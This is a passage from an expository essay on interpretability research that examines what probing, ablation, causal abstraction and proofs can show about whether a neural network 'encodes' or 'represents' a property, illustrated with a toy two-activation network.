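| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Association | Linear probes, records of which latents are active | "is decodable from", "correlates with", "predicts" |
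| 2. Intervention | Patching, ablation, steering | "mediates", "causally affects", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Tests of necessity or uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

A claim's gap is the rung of its wording minus the rung of its method, or zero if the wording is on the lower rung. For example, the claim that "the model encodes X" has a gap of two if it is based on training a probe.

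Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. Papers on circuits had the highest average rate, 64%, often because they used patching and then wrote about "the circuit". Papers on practical applications had the lowest, 35%. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps. In 12 cases the gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, and not counting these as gaps lowers the overall rate to 47%.

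These numbers are uncertain because they depend on which model does the grading. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the original grading under human oversight. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, then graded all the claims using identical instructions. Joshi and colleagues had set a target in advance of an agreement score above 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The models reached 0.66 on the methods but only 0.56 on the wording. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% depending on the model, and was 41.9% in Claude Opus 4.5's second grading.

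The graders also deliberately put "may encode" on the same rung as "encodes", because the study was meant to measure what a hasty reader might take away. This probably made little difference, since the notes mention an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims.

A bigger problem is that the paper grades "encodes" inconsistently. Its instructions to graders put the verb on the top rung, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. By the checklist, a probing paper that says "encodes" has no gap between its wording and its test. The headline figure therefore depends partly on how this one verb is graded.

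The study shows that the field has no agreed scale for how strong a claim each verb makes. The findings may still be right, and Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the study as evidence against them. For example, one of the papers they used to calibrate the grading claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm, and several groups have since replicated its results.

### Whether the probe has learned the task by itself

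Probes are a good test of the proposal because researchers were arguing about what probe accuracy shows long before anyone applied Pearl's ladder to it. One early worry was that a probe, being a trained model itself, might learn a task from its own training examples instead of finding the answer in the activations.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model called ELMo. They also created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, which it kept in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

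| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the largest predicts meaningless labels almost as well. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because the first layer makes it easier to identify each word.

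Others have criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. Prompting scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper concludes that a good score on random labels needn't come from the probe alone.

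In the toy network, h2 would pass a control task easily. If many sentences are given random yes-or-no labels, a probe on h2 can't memorise them, because h2 has only two possible values. It will be right about half the time, whereas it is always right about Z. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property. In that sense h2 encodes Z, even though the network ignores h2.

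### Removing what the probe found

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can read. They trained a linear probe for some property on the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words. They deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random directions.

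Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Its accuracy was this high because the input included the words it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Words predicted after removing it (%) | Words predicted after random removal (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical links between words | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
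| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases much better than guessing, which would score about 59%. Yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in an earlier layer and no longer need it by the layer where it was removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that information can be decodable at a layer without being used from that layer onward.

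Joshi and colleagues misreport this study in an appendix. They write that removing part-of-speech information had minimal effect on BERT, when in fact it had a large one.

The size of the effect is less certain. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original removal method, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property in two of the three cases. The method is very destructive. Removing the grammatical links took 779 steps, each deleting one direction, and this version of BERT has only 768 activations per word, so deleting that many random directions leaves practically nothing.

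Mean projection and LEACE, the two newer methods in the title, delete only one direction per class, so 45 for the finer parts of speech. BERT still predicted 65% of words correctly after mean projection and 71% after LEACE, compared with about 94% after deleting 45 random directions. So BERT relies on part-of-speech information to predict words, but much less than the first experiment suggested.

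### What newer experiments add

*Decodability is Not Causality* examines a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2, a language model from Google. The researchers told the model to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements, and to answer incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction down into latents, and ranked the latents by how closely they aligned with the probe. They also ranked the latents by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Only two latents were in the top 16 of both rankings.

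Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random latents changed 1%. The first result is unsurprising because the researchers chose those latents partly for their influence on the answer. The small effect of the latents most closely aligned with a truth probe is more informative. The difference was smaller (12% against 8.5%) when the researchers chose the latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The main results also come from one probe on one model.

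It would also be wrong to call the influential latents "honesty features". In one test, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, without making the model's answers more accurate.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer picked out the right answer in 74% of the cases where the model had given a wrong one, compared with about 2% expected by chance. The paper presents this as support for the hypothesis that the information was "present but not used". The result shows that the information was present, but not that it was unused, because the model might have used the right answer and given more weight to a wrong one.

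Even the word "present" needs care. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may be recognising individual words and getting the category as a by-product. Probe scores are also hard to compare. In a speech model, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these scores don't measure how much of the activations each property accounts for. The paper proposes the reverse, an "encoding probe" that reconstructs the activations from known properties.

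Researchers can also conclude too much from a failed probe. Elazar and colleagues assumed that a model can't be using information if a probe for it does no better than chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* gives a reason for caution, since patching the middle layers of its object-counting models changed the answer even though probes could barely read the count there. When the researchers patched one object's middle-layer activations from a picture of three objects into a picture of one, the answer went up to 2 and never to 3. So those activations affect the count, but the result is too weak to say that they store it.

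### What can be said about h1 and h2

In the toy network, probing and ablation support different sentences.

| Sentence | Supported by the probe alone? | Supported by ablation alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z is decodable from h1 | Yes | No |
| Z is decodable from h2 | Yes | No |
| Removing h1 changes the output for French sentences | No | Yes |
| Removing h2 leaves the output unchanged | No | Yes |
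| h1 is the part that detects French | No | No |

Ablating h1 can't replace probing it. In a different network, h1 could always be 1, h2 could equal Z, and the output could be 3 × h1 × h2. Removing h1 from that network would have exactly the same effect as in the toy network, though its h1 carries no information about French.

Ablating h2 alone also doesn't show that the network makes no use of it. If both activations equalled Z and the output were 3 × max(h1, h2), removing h2 would change nothing because h1 would still be there, but h2 would be a working backup. Removing h1 instead would distinguish the two cases, since the output would stay at 3 in the network with the backup and fall to 0 in the toy network. A large network has far more possible backups than anyone can test.

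Even all the results together don't support the last sentence, because an earlier layer may have done the detecting and h1 may only pass on the result. "The network represents French in h1" is a further claim, and accounts differ on what else it requires.

### "Encodes" as shorthand

Many researchers would call this requirement fussy. When they write that a layer encodes part of speech, they mean that a probe can read it from the layer, and their colleagues know this. Joshi and colleagues concede that the word is often used this way. The older probing literature also supports these researchers. Hewitt and Liang ask whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has merely learned the task, and Elazar and colleagues contrast the information a model encodes with the information it uses. A reader who knows these papers won't think that "encodes" means "uses".

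Joshi and colleagues worry about people who skim an abstract or cite it in a policy document, especially now that such findings inform decisions about safety. Their worry is plausible, but their study measured what the wording could suggest and didn't test what readers understood.

A stronger reason to avoid the shorthand is that its meaning varies. "Encodes" can mean that a probe can read the property, that the information was in the activations and didn't come from the probe's own training, or that the network computes with it. Results on h2 and on BERT's phrase boundaries show that some of these can be true when others are false. An author can avoid the problem by defining the word at the start or by writing "is decodable from", which is two words longer.

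### One quantity, several procedures

Requiring wording to match the test may also seem like a return to Bridgman's rule, under which each kind of probe and each way of removing information would need its own concept.

Joshi and colleagues can answer this with their distinction between an estimand, the quantity to be measured, and an estimator, a procedure for approximating it from data. Several estimators can approximate the same estimand, some of them badly. In the repeated amnesic probing experiments, removing information about the finer parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 80 points with the original method, 29 with mean projection and 23 with LEACE. Under Bridgman's rule, these would be correct measurements of three different things. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues treat them as three attempts to measure how much BERT relies on part of speech, and conclude that the original method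 is the worst. Their evidence is that, with that method, random deletions did even more damage than the targeted ones, and giving the model the correct labels back repaired less of the damage than with the newer methods.

This answers the objection that nobody could ask whether a procedure measures the right thing, but it doesn't fully answer Hempel's complaint about too many concepts. The two newer methods still disagree by about six points, and both test only for information that a linear probe could read, so an exact statement of the quantity has to mention linear probes.

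## The view that "represents" is allowed once set conditions are met

Joshi and colleagues begin with an experiment and ask which verbs it supports. Harding (2023), a philosopher, instead begins with the word "represents", in the sense common in the philosophy of cognitive science. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, she sets out the conditions part of a network must meet for the word to apply, then looks for experiments that could show whether it meets them.

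In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT, after extra training to judge grammar, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. That suggestion can be right or wrong only if there is some fact about what BERT takes the word to be. Many machine-learning researchers call any intermediate activation a "representation", and in that sense BERT has a representation of "waltzes" whatever it takes the word for. Harding wants a sense of "representation" in which the researcher's suggestion could turn out to be false.

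### Information, use and the possibility of error

Harding divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which turns the input into activations, and a downstream part, which turns the activations into the output. She suggests that the activations represent a property, relative to a given task, if they meet three conditions:

- Information: the activations bear information about the property.
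- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Researchers test the first condition with probes. For the second, Harding defines an intervention called "ablate", which targets the information that probes can find and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. If this harms the network's performance on its task more than a control intervention does, the network was using the information. The amnesic probing of Elazar and colleagues was an earlier test of this kind. For the third condition, Harding defines two more interventions, "modify" and "correct", which change the label that the downstream part of the network treats the input as having. To check the explanation about "waltzes", a researcher could change BERT's activations so that they indicate a noun and see whether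 BERT accepts the sentence.

In the toy network, h1 and h2 both meet the first condition, since each equals Z. Only h1 meets the second. To test the third, a researcher can start with an English sentence, for which Z is 0 and the activations (h1, h2) are (0, 0). If she patches in (1, 0), the network outputs 3, as it would for a French sentence. If she patches in (0, 1), a probe on h2 would misclassify the sentence as French, but the network still outputs the correct answer, 0.

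The third condition is needed because information alone leaves no room for mistakes. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes a usage in which information is always true and only a representation can be false, so a liar misrepresents the world but does not give false information about it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wears prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, and so reaches left for an object on the right. The states of this person's visual system depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's, so they carry as much information, yet it seems natural to say that those states get the location wrong. Similarly, if h1 were 1 − Z, it would carry as much information about Z as it does now, but the network would output 3 for every English sentence. That is an error only because the network's task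 is to output 3 for French.

By itself, though, the third condition excludes very little. If a patch is enough to show that an activation could misrepresent Z, nearly any activation that meets the first two conditions also meets the third, because a researcher can always patch it. h2 fails the third condition for the same reason it fails the second. The condition matters more when someone wants to explain a mistake the network makes without interference, as in the "waltzes" case.

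Harding calls the three conditions building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a definition. She expects different philosophers to fill them in differently, but says that people who build language systems could in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient. Her list is convenient for sorting the evidence for real claims. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, write that language models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences, in which phrases sit inside larger phrases. They cite probing, which bears on the information condition, and causal interventions, which bear on the use condition. They also accept that the models' internal analyses of sentences can be wrong, which is the kind of error the third condition concerns.

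### Conditions without error

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions and leaves out misrepresentation. An internal state of a system represents a feature if:

- Information: the state carries information about the feature.
- Exploitability: the system can exploit that information.
- Behaviour: exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
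- Role: the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

("Feature" here means a property of the input or the world, not a part of the network.) Yetman measures information as mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(Z) is the average uncertainty about the feature Z, and H(Z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the state R is known. If half of all sentences are French, H(Z) is one bit. Knowing either h1 or h2 reduces this to zero, so each activation carries one bit about Z, which meets the condition because any amount above zero does.

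Yetman also suggests using probes to test exploitability, reasoning that if a small linear probe can find the information, the much larger network should be able to find it too. This reasoning fails for h2 in the toy network. A linear probe reads h2 perfectly, but the network can't exploit h2 unless someone changes the weight from it to the output, which is 0. h2 still doesn't qualify as a representation, because it doesn't meet the last two conditions.

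Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman uses robustness to separate representation from a look-up table, which stores an answer for each input it has seen and can't deal with new ones. In one study Yetman cites, researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and left out a quarter of the game tree. The model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, against 99.99% for the best model trained without the gap. That is hard to explain if the model was looking up stored games. However, Yetman doesn't think good behaviour proves that there is a representation, and to find out, one has to look inside the system. A driver who reaches a school from a new starting point may have used a map, or she may have tried every road.

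Yetman also uses maps to argue against a misrepresentation condition. Harding follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in linking representation to a system's successes and misrepresentation to its failures. But a driver with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if she lines it up the wrong way round with her compass. Another driver, who keeps to the highways, will do fine with a map that is wrong about everything else. So a map's accuracy can't explain a driver's success or failure unless we also know how she uses the map. Yetman adds in a footnote that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false.

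The two drivers show that error and failure don't always occur together. The example is consistent with Harding's condition, which requires only that error be possible. Both maps could be wrong about a street, and one is wrong about most streets. The point about knowledge is more awkward for her, but it concerns a person's state of mind, and both philosophers say they are writing about parts of systems.

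Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. Someone with a map of Toronto can get from anywhere in the city to anywhere else, and "she has a map" should explain all those trips. But the word "robust" brings back some of this dependence on the task. An earlier study found that BERT tended to judge that one sentence implies another whenever the first contains all of the second's words. This shortcut works on common test sets but fails on one that researchers designed to expose it. Yetman accepts that whether such behaviour is robust depends on the task and the environment.

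### Which sense of the word

Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, separate four aspects of an internal state rather than choosing a single definition. These are whether the state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. A state can have some of these properties and lack others. The retina's output contains useful information about which object is in view, but in a format that needs much more processing. A rat's brain might contain details of a maze wall's texture in a usable format, although they don't help the rat find food.

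Their survey then groups concepts of representation into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information is a representation, so your heart rate represents how excited you are. Level 2 covers states whose information the system could use, and Level 3 covers states whose information it does use.

| Standard | h1 | h2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harding: information | Yes | Yes |
| Harding: use | Yes | No |
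| Harding: misrepresentation | Yes | No |
| Yetman: exploitability | Yes | Yes by the probe test, no with the present weights |
| Yetman: behaviour and role | Yes | No |
| Baker and colleagues, Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues, Level 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues, Level 3 | Yes | No |

Baker and colleagues don't regard the later levels as more correct. A researcher who wants to compare how much information two layers carry needs only Level 1, and arguing about real representation would be a distraction. A researcher who wants to explain why the toy network outputs 3 needs Level 3. It is therefore acceptable to write "h2 represents Z" if the author states which level is meant. Without that, the phrase can mislead readers into assuming Level 3.

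### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Showing that a network uses some information doesn't show how the network uses it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt Harding's three criteria for representations and add a standard for whole explanations: an explanation should match the network's activations at each layer, as well as its outputs, on the data in question.

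In the toy network, even getting the output and every activation right on ordinary inputs is not enough to single out one explanation. One explanation is that the network triples h1, and another is that it triples h2. Both pass this test because h1 and h2 are always equal on ordinary inputs. Telling them apart requires intervening on the network.

Causal abstraction is a formal way of doing this. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables match interventions on the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from animal psychology, which is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Two diamonds followed by two smiling faces should get "yes" because both pairs match. Two different shapes followed by a smile and a frown should also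 get "yes" because neither pair matches. If only one pair matches, the answer is "no".

A simple algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables. B1 records whether the first pair matches, B2 records whether the second pair matches, and the answer is "yes" if B1 and B2 are equal.

Geiger and colleagues also construct by hand a small network that implements this algorithm. For the second pair of inputs, x3 and x4, two of the network's activations are max(0, x3 − x4) and max(0, x4 − x3). Both are 0 when the inputs match, and exactly one is positive when they differ. B2 therefore corresponds to whether these two activations are equal, and no single neuron stands for it.

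To check the correspondence, a researcher carries out interchange interventions:

1. She matches each variable of the algorithm to some of the network's activations.
2. She picks two inputs, called the base and the source.
3. She runs the algorithm on the source and notes the value of B2. Then she runs it on the base, but with B2 set to the value from the source, and notes the answer.
4. She does the same in the network, running it on the base with the activations for B2 swapped in from the source.
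5. She compares the two answers, and repeats the procedure for many pairs of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs on which the algorithm and the network give the same answer. Suppose both pairs of values match in the base, so the answer is "yes", while in the source x3 is 1 and x4 is 0. When B2 is taken from the source, the algorithm answers "no". In the network, the two activations change from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the output also changes to "no". An interchange intervention is thus a patch whose result can be predicted from the algorithm.

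For the toy network, the algorithm is to compute B = Z and output 3 × B.

| Z in base | Z in source | Algorithm, B swapped | Network, h1 swapped | Network, h2 swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If half the sentences are French and the researcher draws base and source independently, the four rows are equally common. Swapping h1 then matches the algorithm every time, and swapping h2 matches it half the time. The h2 swap matches only in rows where base and source agree, so that the swap changes nothing. Unbalanced data has more of these rows. If a share q of the sentences is French, h2 scores q² + (1 − q)², which is 82% when q is 0.9. A high score therefore means little unless one knows what an idle part of the network would score on the same pairs.

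Geiger and colleagues connect this to Harding's conditions. B2 carries information about whether the two faces match, and the algorithm uses that information. B2 can also misrepresent the faces, since setting it to "different" when both are smiling would make the answer wrong. They suggest that the network's activations get their content from the variables they correspond to.

Real errors are harder for this view to explain. Suppose that h1 were also 1 for one English sentence, "He ordered the soup du jour". The network would then match an algorithm that checks whether a sentence is French on every input but one. It would perfectly match a second algorithm, which checks whether a sentence is either French or that sentence about soup. If the second algorithm is the right description, h1 has never misrepresented anything. Geiger and colleagues recognise this difficulty and conclude that misrepresentation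 seems to depend on preferring some algorithms to others that fit better, perhaps because the preferred ones are simpler or predict more. So measuring fit alone cannot establish that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb.

### When the mapping does the work

In the first step, the researcher has a lot of freedom in choosing how to match variables to activations. Training rarely produces a network as tidy as the handmade one. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the task with two pairs, they couldn't match B1 and B2 to any sets of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the same activations along different axes. Their method, called distributed alignment search, trains the rotation to make the interchange interventions agree with the algorithm as often as possible.

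A new description can change the result even in the toy network. Let u = h1 − h2 and v = h2. This loses no information, since h1 = u + v. On real inputs, u is always 0 and v always equals Z. If a researcher swaps v and keeps u fixed, h1 changes along with h2 to the source's value of Z, so the network matches the algorithm 100% of the time. Swapping h2 while keeping h1 fixed scores 50%, even though v and h2 have the same value on every input.

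Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated. They prove that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, in the sense that all the interchange interventions agree, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
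- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations from which the rest of the network would produce it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions explain how this is possible. Because every input produces different activations, the mapping can distinguish each combination of base and source. Because every answer can be reached from some set of activations, the mapping can then supply activations that produce the algorithm's answer. In effect the mapping is an enormous look-up table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

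The theorem doesn't cover the toy network's two activations, because they are (1, 1) for every French sentence and so break the second assumption. Nobody could find an algorithm in them that begins by checking whether the first word is "Le". Large language models retain more information about their input. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if one ignores rounding.

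Hilary Putnam and John Searle made a similar argument decades ago. They said that if any mapping from physical states to program states is allowed, almost any object runs almost any program. Newman raised a related objection to Russell, that claims about the existence of some structure are nearly always true.

The theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They first used a small three-layer network that had learned the task with two pairs. With linear mappings, the match to the algorithm became much worse in the third layer, and a researcher might have concluded that B1 and B2 are easier to find in earlier layers. With flexible non-linear mappings, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer supported that conclusion. The most flexible mappings scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

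They then tested Pythia language models, with between 31 million and 410 million weights, on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which encodes which of the two names is repeated. Non-linear mappings matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. Untrained models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, but the mappings worked anyway. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a non-linear mapping with eight layers scored close to 100% at every stage of training. A linear mapping's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

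One algorithm for the task with two pairs copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Every kind of mapping scored only about 50% on it. Sutter and colleagues think their mappings were too small, because the network does seem to retain the first object. Geiger and colleagues write as though the difficulty were general, saying that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required interventions, but that is true only of this algorithm.

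### Restricting the mapping, or testing it on new inputs

The obvious reply is to allow only linear mappings. Later layers can easily read information stored linearly, and the linear scores for Pythia followed what the model could do. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly and uses, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables that way.

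Sutter and colleagues sympathise with this reply but don't think they can justify it. Researchers are still trying to find out whether networks store information linearly, and a method that assumes this can't also test it. Some of their linear mappings scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that those mappings had learned part of the task themselves. In the toy network, the mapping to u and v is also linear, so a linearity requirement wouldn't exclude it. Allowing only rotations would exclude that mapping but still permit the diagonal direction, which passes every interchange intervention and includes h2.

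Another reply is to test the mapping on inputs that were not used to train it. Sutter and colleagues did this with the Pythia models. They trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, and it did badly. It had done well on unseen sentences with familiar names, so the choice of new inputs greatly affects the result.

Geiger and colleagues build their own answer on this. They accept that with no limit on the mapping, and given Sutter's assumptions, every network implements every algorithm for its task. They keep this permissive definition of "implements" because such a mapping still lets a researcher control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they argue that not every true claim of this kind explains something. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces because she compares the two relations, she should also manage it with arrows that point up or down.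 If she can't, she wasn't comparing relations in general. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear mappings helped to predict how models would behave on changed versions of a task, such as one that gives a price in Turkish lira and asks whether it lies between two numbers.

Testing on new inputs seems the better of the two replies, since it doesn't assume an answer to the question about linearity. It also lets the word "represents" support predictions that go beyond the evidence, as "white phosphorus" does in Hempel's account. But a mapping that fails on new inputs could still be right about the old ones, because the network may process the new ones differently. And other mappings may pass the same tests, a problem that also affects circuits.

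### Asking for a proof

Testing on new inputs always leaves others untested, so the strictest standard is a mathematical guarantee that covers every input. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what such a guarantee would involve for very small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list.

They prove a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 90% of lists". Running the network on every list gives the exact figure and requires no understanding of how the network works, but the number of lists grows very quickly. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million. An explanation can reduce the computation. If the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a program can check how strongly each number attracts attention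 and how reliably the network copies it, without running the network on every list.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, describes the general method. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a figure that the network's accuracy can't fall below. The more faithful the explanation is to the network, the closer this figure is to the true accuracy and the less computation the proof needs, so the method evaluates explanations as well as networks. Even a vague or mistaken explanation can't produce a false guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite further work on such proofs from 2024 and 2025.

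Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their transformers had a single layer and lacked several standard components. They couldn't significantly shorten the proof for the part of the network that determines what an attention head writes to the output, and the proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about the networks. The main obstacle was the small differences between what the explanation predicts and what the weights do. A guarantee has to hold even if all of these differences do as much damage as possible at once, and their combined effect can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might have to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

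Guarantees about a circuit are hard to obtain for the same reason. In the toy network, the claim that h1 is the whole circuit takes one line to prove. The output is 3 × h1 + 0 × h2, which equals 3 × h1 for every value of h2. This proof covers more cases than any number of ablations could. In a large network, the proof would have to cover every value that the omitted parts might take and trace the effects through many non-linear layers.

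A proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for "the largest number in the list" but not for "French". A researcher could prove a bound on the network's accuracy for a fixed list of labelled sentences, but she could measure that accuracy directly by running the network on the list. If researchers needed a proof before using "represents", they could use it about the largest number in a list but hardly ever about language.

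## Features as real unseen parts or as tools for prediction

A researcher who says that a network contains a French feature may mean that the feature exists whether or not anyone finds it, as an electron does. Philosophers call this view realism. Or she may mean only that a number calculated from the activations helps her predict what the network will do, a view called instrumentalism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists who argue that understanding a network means finding the variables its computation uses, which are generally neither neurons nor weights. They call these variables features and describe them as unseen entities that researchers must posit and then discover, like subatomic particles. They don't assume that features are directions or that a sparse autoencoder will find them, but they think a trained network that performs well on new inputs has one ideal explanation, in terms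 of the structures it has learned. They call this the ur-explanation and judge a researcher's account by how closely it matches.

### Four conditions on an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, which takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word. A chatbot also includes software that picks the words and may run searches or call other programs. The reasoning a chatbot writes out before its answer therefore doesn't count as a model-level explanation of that answer, because the whole system produced that text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this restriction is a historical accident of the field and that people mostly deal with whole systems.

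An ontic explanation mentions only things that exist. Suppose someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation gives each step from cause to effect, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example from machine learning is a 2023 theory of why some networks suddenly begin to generalise late in training. The theory appeals to the "efficiency" of competing circuits, which they regard as a hypothetical measure and not a real entity.

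A causal-mechanistic explanation describes the parts and every step of the process. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" mentions only real things but leaves out the steps, so it does not qualify. Correlations, such as predicting ice cream sales from shark attacks, don't qualify either. Nor do purposes ("the heart exists to pump blood") or general laws ("the rod expanded because all metals expand when heated"). An account of how the rod's atoms vibrate more and move apart would qualify. In the toy network, "it outputs 3 because its job is to mark French" does not qualify because it states a purpose.

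An explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would count against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no example of what this excludes, but one would be the claim that a French feature produces the output and that, whenever an experiment fails to find it, other parts are compensating. Compensation does happen in real networks, but this claim fits every result unless its author says which parts compensate and when.

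These four conditions don't require an explanation to use features. For any input, a researcher can list every number the network computes, in order, and this list seems to meet all four. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a list always exists and amounts to a formal proof of the network's output for that input. They reject it as a good explanation because it is long and unilluminating, so the reason to use features is to keep the explanation short.

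### Hidden, or not yet defined

Physicists proposed electrons to explain effects they could measure only roughly and from outside. Network researchers can read every weight and activation exactly, change any of them, and repeat the experiment with the same result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who could see every subatomic particle and move each atom at will. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the same point about training in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Researchers know the rule that updates the weights and can record every step, so they see complexity, not opacity, as the obstacle to a theory.

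It is therefore unclear in what sense features are unseen. The quantity h1 − h2 isn't on the toy network's printout, but anyone can get it exactly by subtraction. Likewise, once someone has written down the formula for a latent, or for any direction in a large model, anyone can calculate its value on any input. Researchers don't know which formula to write down, but no feature of this kind is hidden in the way that electrons were.

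A computer simulation of a gas is a closer comparison. The program stores the position and velocity of every molecule but has no entry for temperature. A student could have all these numbers and still not think of averaging the molecules' kinetic energy. Once she does, she can calculate the temperature exactly and predict which of two boxes of gas will warm the other. She chose the definition, but whether it works depends on the gas, and most other averages would not have let her make this prediction.

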